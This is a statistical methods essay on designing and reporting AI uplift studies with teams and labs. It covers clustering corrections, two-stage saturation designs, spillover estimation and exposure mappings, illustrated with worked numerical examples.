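No reporting standard deals specifically with uplift studies of teams, so researchers have to combine several. CONSORT, the usual checklist for randomized trials in medicine, has an extension for trials that randomize clusters. It includes items on how the sample size and analysis allowed for clustering, how many clusters each arm began and ended with, and the intraclass correlation for each main outcome. The main part of STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers benchmark tests, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, including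 stating what a study does and does not have the power to show. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends reporting exact *p*-values, effects in original units, and data that later researchers can pool with other studies.

For a study with few teams, these recommendations translate into the following:

| Report | Detail |
|---|---|
| Units | What the researchers randomized, what they scored and what they analysed |
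| Counts | Teams and people in each arm at assignment, at the end and in the analysis |
| Teams | Size, skills, and whether members already knew one another |
| Similarity | The intraclass correlation in each arm, with an interval |
| Method | The main analysis, its correction for few teams and its degrees of freedom |
| Result | The effect in original units, with a 95 percent interval |
| Sensitivity | The minimum detectable effect, and the uplift that would have caused concern |
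| Sharing | What passed between participants, between which teams and how the researchers know |

If each team produces one joint result, there is no intraclass correlation (ICC) to report, and the useful figure for planning later studies is the standard deviation between teams. Readers also need to know what a reported ICC refers to, because researchers use the same statistic to measure agreement between judges. High agreement between judges is good, and guidelines suggest an ICC of at least 0.70, but a high ICC among members of a team means that the study needs more people.

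The account of sharing should include accidents with shared equipment. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a participant who contaminates a laboratory hood and spoils the next user's samples. Researchers should also state whether participants had colleagues in other teams. The 45 people in RAND's 15 cells came from two organisations, RAND and Gryphon Scientific, so some may well have known members of other cells.

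Publishing each team's score takes little effort and lets readers check almost everything else. Security concerns seldom prevent this, since a table of scores doesn't show what a plan contained. Mouton and colleagues published all the scores but withheld the names of the models. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from it in the report.

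An interval matters most for a null result, because it shows whether the study ruled out all but trivial uplift or could hardly have detected any effect. The guidelines' template for stating a finding covers the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect and its interval, the comparison and the period. For RAND's study, the statement would read roughly as follows: among three-person teams of researchers who spent seven weeks writing an attack plan, access to one of two models from the summer of 2023, compared with the internet alone, changed the viability score by −0.2 points on a nine-point scale (95 percent interval −1.2 to 0.8).

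### Widening an interval that ignored clustering

Readers will often meet studies that assigned whole teams to the arms but analysed people as if they were independent. They can make a rough correction without the original data. The half-width of a confidence interval is the distance from the estimate to either end. For *G* teams of about *m* people and an intraclass correlation of ρ,

corrected half-width = published half-width × √[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] × *t* / 1.96.

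The quantity under the square root is the design effect. The last factor replaces the normal distribution's 1.96 with the value of *t* for *G* − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for six teams and 2.23 for twelve.

The TRIGGER trial can be used to test this rule. An analysis that ignored clustering gave a difference of −0.7 units of blood, with an interval from −1.1 to −0.4 (a half-width of 0.35) and *p* below 0.001. The six clusters had an average of 156 patients and the estimated ICC was 0.01, so the design effect is 2.55. The corrected half-width is 0.35 × 1.60 × 1.42 = 0.79, which gives an interval from about −1.5 to 0.1. Kahan and colleagues properly analysed the cluster averages and obtained a similar interval, from −1.6 to 0.3. Both intervals include zero, so the evidence for a difference was weak despite the small *p*-value in the first analysis.

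For typical uplift designs, the published half-width needs multiplying by these factors:

| Total clusters | Teams of 3, ρ = 0.2 | Teams of 3, ρ = 0.5 | Labs of 19, ρ = 0.05 | Labs of 19, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Readers who don't know the ICC can try a low and a high value. The factors apply only when all members of a cluster were in the same arm. If the researchers randomized people within teams, differences between teams largely cancel out, and the correction would make the interval too wide. The correction also accounts only for imprecision and doesn't remove bias from spillover.

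Suppose a developer tests 60 people in 20 teams of three and reports an uplift of 2 percentage points, with an interval from −18 to 22 that ignores clustering. If an uplift of 25 points would call for stronger safeguards, the study seems to exclude it. But with an ICC of 0.5, accounting for clustering widens the interval to about −28 to 32. Even with an ICC of 0.2, the upper limit is about 27 points, still above 25.

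## Designing the study to measure spillover

Separate rooms and rules against sharing suppress spillover, so a study that uses them cannot show how large it would otherwise have been. To measure spillover, researchers have to let people interact normally and vary how many of them have AI. A two-stage design, also called a randomized saturation design, does this. Hudgens and Halloran analysed it in 2008, and economists have since used it to study job training and cash transfers.

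### Randomizing twice

For a study in laboratories, the steps are:

1. Enrol everyone, record who belongs to which lab and run the baseline tests.
2. Randomly assign each lab a treated share, such as 0, 50 or 100 percent.
3. Within each lab, randomly choose which members get AI, in exactly the number that the share requires.
4. Let people work together as usual, and score each person separately.

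The labs assigned to each treatment share are alike on average, so researchers can measure the effect of colleagues' AI access by comparing control participants in half-treated labs with those in untreated labs. AI users and control participants within a half-treated lab are also alike on average, so comparing them shows the effect of a person's own access.

The design relies on partial interference, the assumption that spillover stays inside each lab. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) also assumes that only the number of colleagues with AI matters, not who they are. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) needs that second assumption to hold only on average. An experienced technician with AI may well help colleagues more than a new student would. Choosing AI users at random averages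 over such differences, but the result then describes spillover from a randomly chosen user, not spillover in a lab that gives its only account to the technician.

The share of participants assigned to treatment can also differ from the share of the whole group that is treated. Baird and colleagues cite a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and treated 80 percent of those, so only 20 percent of all households received the treatment. Similarly, if half of a lab's members join an uplift study, only half the people in a "fully treated" lab may have AI. If the other half already use AI, no lab is untreated, and the study measures effects relative to that existing level of use.

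### An example with 24 labs

Suppose researchers recruit 24 labs of 20 people and assign eight labs to each share. The success rates are invented:

| Labs | AI users | Control participants |
|---|---|---|
| 8 untreated | – | 20% |
| 8 half treated | 38% | 27% |
| 8 fully treated | 42% | – |

The effects defined earlier are then:

- direct effect: 38 − 27 = 11 points
- spillover effect: 27 − 20 = 7 points
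- total effect: 38 − 20 = 18 points
- everyone with AI against nobody with it: 42 − 20 = 22 points

AI users also do 4 points better when the rest of their lab has AI (42 against 38 percent).

If the researchers had given AI to half the members of each of the 24 labs, they would have estimated an uplift of about 11 points, half the 22-point gain from giving it to a whole lab. With typical similarity within labs (an intraclass correlation, ρ, of 0.05), the 95 percent interval would have run from about 3 to 19 points, which excludes the 22-point gain. If a developer required stronger safeguards at an uplift of 15 points, the estimate would have fallen below that threshold about five times in six. The study would also have overstated how often people succeed without AI, because its control participants would have succeeded 27 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

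Ignoring the shares in the analysis would waste the design. Across all 24 labs, AI users average 40.7 percent and control participants 22.3 percent. The difference of 18.3 points is close to the total effect only by coincidence, and is not an estimate of any of the four effects. Baird and colleagues instead use a regression with a separate term for each combination of access and share:

success = β₀ + β₁(AI user, half-treated lab) + β₂(control, half-treated lab) + β₃(AI user, fully treated lab) + error

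Here β₀ is 20, β₁ is 18, β₂ is 7 and β₃ is 22, and the direct effect is β₁ − β₂. The standard errors have to allow for similarity within labs.

Half-treated labs can also lead a study to overstate uplift. Baird and colleagues give the example of job training that creates no new jobs and only moves existing ones from untrained to trained people. Similarly, AI users in a half-treated lab might get to a scarce incubator first, so that 26 percent of them succeed and only 14 percent of their colleagues do. If the success rate is 20 percent both in labs where everyone has AI and in labs where nobody does, AI adds nothing overall, but a study run only in half-treated labs would report an uplift of 12 percentage points.

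A shared campus or chat group breaks the assumption of partial interference. Suppose people in the untreated labs get enough AI help through a campus chat group to raise their success rate from 20 to 23 percent, and nothing else changes. The estimated spillover falls from 7 to 4 points, the total effect from 18 to 15, and the gain from equipping everyone from 22 to 19. The direct effect stays at 11 because its estimate does not use the untreated labs.

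Researchers can avoid spillover between labs by recruiting labs that have no contact with each other, or by treating the same share of people in every lab on a campus. With the second option, 24 labs on eight campuses would count as only eight clusters. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) drops the assumption that clusters are isolated and finds that the best design may then be neither of the standard ones, which treat either whole clusters or the same share of every cluster.

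### What the extra information costs

Baird and colleagues derive the precision of each estimate. Let *N* be the number of people, *m* the number per lab, *V* the total variance of the outcome, *f* the fraction of labs with treated share α, and *f*₀ the fraction of untreated labs. The variance of the estimated spillover effect is

(*V*/*N*) × {*m*ρ[1/*f* + 1/*f*₀] + (1 − ρ)[1/((1 − α)*f*) + 1/*f*₀]}.

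The first square bracket depends on the number of labs and the second on the number of people being compared. For the total effect, α replaces 1 − α. In the example, *N* is 480, *m* is 20, and *V* is about 0.21, which is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with a success rate of 30 percent. At ρ = 0.05, the results are:

| Effect | True size | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect (80% power) |
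|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11 points | 7 points | 23 points |
| Spillover | 7 points | 8 points | 24 points |
| Total | 18 points | 8 points | 24 points |
| Everyone against nobody | 22 points | 7 points | 22 points |

The last column accounts for the small number of labs. Only the gain from equipping everyone is large enough to detect reliably. The study would have about a 13 percent chance of detecting the spillover, and raising that to 80 percent would take about 245 labs. Recruiting more people in the same labs would help only a little, because the standard error of the spillover estimate cannot fall below about 5 points with eight labs at each share.

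Adding the half-treated labs also makes the main comparison less precise. If the researchers gave AI to everyone in 12 labs and nobody in the other 12, the standard error would be 5.8 points instead of 7.2, and the power to detect the 22-point gain would be about 95 percent instead of 80. The three-share design would need 36 labs to match that precision. A reviewer who only wants to know what a fully equipped group can do should therefore prefer the two-share design.

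A spillover estimate from two dozen labs can still be useful if researchers report its interval. In the example, an estimate of 7 points would have an interval from about −10 to 24. This would not show that spillover exists, but it would give readers reason not to assume that an individually randomized study in similar labs is free of it.

### Choosing the shares

The best shares depend on which effects the researchers want to estimate. Baird and colleagues compare designs for 100 clusters of ten people with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The standard errors below are in standard deviations of the outcome, and the effects are averages over all the shares above zero:

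| Treated shares | Effect on people treated | Spillover on untreated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100% | 0.087 | Cannot be estimated |
| 0 and 50% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 0, 21 and 88% | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, equally common | 0.113 | 0.120 |

Using more treatment shares lets researchers see how spillover changes as more people are treated, but it makes each average effect less precise. To match the precision of the design with shares of 0 and 50 percent, the five-share design would need about a third more clusters to estimate the effect on people treated and half more to estimate the spillover.

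Baird and colleagues find that when researchers use only one share above zero and care equally about both effects, the best share is 50 percent, with 41 to 50 percent of clusters left untreated. The untreated group should be large because it is the comparison for both AI users and their untreated colleagues. In the 24-lab example, however, the equal split is good enough. Moving to ten untreated labs and seven at each other share would raise the standard error of the direct effect by about 7 percent and change the other three standard errors by less than 2 percent.

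The best design for measuring how quickly spillover grows with the treated share assigns each cluster to one of two widely separated shares, such as 13 and 87 percent, and leaves no cluster untreated. It suits few uplift studies, because researchers need untreated clusters to estimate the gain over having no AI.

None of the shares in the 24-lab example gives the uplift for a lone AI user. Extrapolating linearly from the success rates of AI users at 50 and 100 percent suggests that a single user in a lab would succeed about 34 percent of the time, a gain of 14 points, but the relationship may not be linear. Researchers could include labs with exactly one AI user, just as one published design examined by Baird and colleagues included households with exactly one treated member. But eight such labs would supply only eight AI users, and the standard error would be about 17 points. For a threat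 model of a lone novice, a separate group of people working alone would be more informative.

### Giving AI to one team member, to all or to none

For a team of three, the natural options are to give AI access to no members, one member or all three. The last two match threat models described earlier, in which one member of a group uses AI or everyone does. Comparing these two conditions also matters for safeguards, because if one user brings a team most of the benefit, blocking most of the members' accounts will achieve little.

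Researchers should randomly designate one member of every team as the potential AI user before assigning conditions. They can then compare designated members across all three conditions, and do the same for their teammates. If the threat model specifies who would have access, such as the member who knows how to get past a model's refusals, researchers should designate the person in that role instead of choosing at random, including in teams that get no AI.

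The rules for the one-user condition need to specify whether teammates may look at the screen or dictate questions. Unlike the experiment by Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, a study of one skilled intermediary would need to give only that person a login while letting the team talk freely.

With individual scores, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and success rates near 30 percent, a study with 35 teams in each condition could detect a spillover of about 22 percentage points with 80 percent power. That already requires 105 teams and 315 people across the three conditions. If each team submits one joint result, the original plan of 75 units per arm requires 225 teams, which is enough to detect a rise in success from 18.8 percent when no one has AI to 40.4 percent when everyone does. If the success rate for teams with one AI user is halfway between these, distinguishing them from fully equipped teams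 would take about 330 teams in each condition. Most studies will be able to compare teams where everyone has AI with teams where no one does, and should treat the one-user condition as exploratory.

### What an ordinary trial can still reveal

Researchers who did not plan to measure spillover may still learn something about it, depending on how much participants differed in the share of their contacts who had AI. If the researchers tossed a coin for each person in teams of three, a quarter of control participants have no teammate with AI, half have one and a quarter have two. In labs of 20, the share varies much less, and about three quarters of labs would have AI assigned to 40 to 60 percent of their members. If the researchers randomized whole teams, they can study only spillover between teams.

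**Exposure mappings.** In 2017, Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii set out a general method for trials in which people have different numbers of contacts. Researchers first define an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts people by their own assignment and their contacts' assignments. For example, the rule might separate control participants who have at least one friend in the AI group from those who have none. Researchers then weight each person by the inverse of the probability that the randomization would put them in their category.

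The weights are necessary because sociable people are more likely to have a friend with AI. Suppose a coin toss decides each person's access, spillover does not exist, and people with more friends do better anyway:

| Friends in the study | Success rate | Controls with no AI-using friend | Controls with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| Three | 40% | 10 | 70 |

Control participants with no AI-using friend succeed 24 percent of the time, and those with at least one succeed about 33 percent of the time, which looks like a spillover of 9 points. A person with three friends has a one-in-eight chance that none of them gets AI, so the ten such people in the third column each get a weight of 8. The 40 people with one friend each get a weight of 2. With the corresponding weights in the last column, both averages become 30 percent and the false spillover disappears. The estimate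 is imprecise because ten people account for half of one average. People with no friends in the study can never have an AI-using friend, so researchers have to leave them out of the comparison.

This method needs a list of each person's contacts, and an incomplete list hides some of the spillover. If the true spillover is 7 points and 40 percent of the supposedly unexposed control participants have an unrecorded friend who uses AI, the estimate falls to about 4 points. Even with a complete list, a poor rule for classifying exposure can mislead, for instance by treating a daily collaborator and a casual acquaintance as equal.

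Researchers should record contacts before anyone gets AI, because access can change those contacts. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarises a field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams, in which an AI system customised with the firm's knowledge made employees more central in collaboration networks. If AI users attract more contacts, the people who seek them out may differ from those who don't, and the randomization no longer determines who is exposed.

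Estimates can depend on when collaboration between comparison authors and AI users is measured. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, an observational study of researchers who write with AI, estimates productivity gains of 20, 47 and 81 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025 after removing comparison authors who had worked with future AI users before the study's treatment period. Removing those who worked with AI users at any time raises the estimates to 25, 51 and 88 percent. The increase could mean that AI users had helped their coauthors, or that authors who later teamed up with AI users were more productive anyway.

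**Randomization tests.** In 2018, Susan Athey, Dean Eckles and Guido Imbens developed tests for whether other people's assignments affect a participant's results. Researchers choose a set of focal participants without looking at the assignments, and hold their assignments and results fixed. They then repeatedly redraw everyone else's assignments by the original procedure, and check whether the focal participants' results follow their contacts' real assignments more closely than the redrawn ones. If other people's access has no effect, the results should follow the real assignments about as closely as they follow a typical redraw.

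A faulty contact list cannot cause extra false positives in this basic test, but it makes real spillover harder to detect. The list matters more when testing narrower hypotheses, such as that AI help passes only between direct collaborators. Liu and colleagues warn that a significant result may then mean that the assumed pattern of influence is wrong, not that the spillover being tested exists.

Liu and colleagues adapt the approach to two-stage designs with few clusters. In the 24-lab example, researchers would compare ten control participants from each half-treated lab with ten randomly chosen members of each untreated lab. They would then shuffle the labels "half treated" and "untreated" among these 16 labs, which allows 12,870 arrangements. They cannot redraw everyone's assignment, because some control participants would then become AI users, and a hypothesis about spillover on control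 participants does not specify how those people would have scored with AI. The number of people chosen from a lab must also not depend on the share of its members assigned to use AI.

In simulations based on a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, a regression with standard errors clustered by area gave false positives 6 to 12 percent of the time when there was no spillover, depending on the outcome, while the randomization test stayed close to the intended 5 percent. Liu and colleagues then applied their tests to the real data, which covered 664 schoolgirls in 41 areas, and found no spillover effects significant at the 5 percent level. Girls who received no offer were about 10 percentage points less likely to have ever been pregnant in areas that offered transfers to two thirds of schoolgirls than in areas that offered none, but the lowest *p*-value for an effect on pregnancy was 0.10. Uplift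 studies with fewer labs than this will often be unable to tell whether such a difference is due to spillover or chance.

Researchers with no information about contacts can still report the simple difference between the arms. Under the conditions discussed earlier, this estimates the quantity Sävje and colleagues proposed, the average effect of a person's own access. In labs where about half the members have AI, that is the 11-point direct effect, not the 22-point gain from equipping the whole lab. The method uses no exposure mapping, so there is no risk of choosing a wrong one.

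### AI experiments so far

No AI-access experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomized the share of each group given AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises earlier frameworks for neglecting spillover, but none of its 33 guidelines describes a two-stage design. In the Procter & Gamble experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, people worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and no pair had only one person with AI. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, a trial of how AI changes the way workers collaborate with peers and supervisors, also compares individuals and teams with and without AI. It is registered to run from July 2026 to February 2027.

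The Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues has the most useful data on contacts. They identified each worker's closest colleagues from emails, meetings and jointly written documents. Workers had seven close colleagues on average, and the median worker had one with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues did not randomize how many of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot, which depended partly on whom each firm recruited and how it distributed its other licences.

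An exposure mapping could recover some random variation from such a trial. If a control worker has four close colleagues who also took part, the number of them who received Copilot was random. Researchers could compare control workers who had the same number of participating colleagues but different numbers with access. This comparison would show directly whether colleagues' access changes the work of people without it, which the published split by coworkers' access does not.

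The same trial shows that the share of people given access to AI can differ greatly from the share who use it. Workers with access used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks on average at one firm and in 75 percent at another. Which firm a worker was in explained about a quarter of the variation in use, while the share of coworkers with access explained almost none. Researchers running a two-stage study should therefore log use in every lab, because a lab where half the people have access but hardly anyone uses it is close to an untreated lab.
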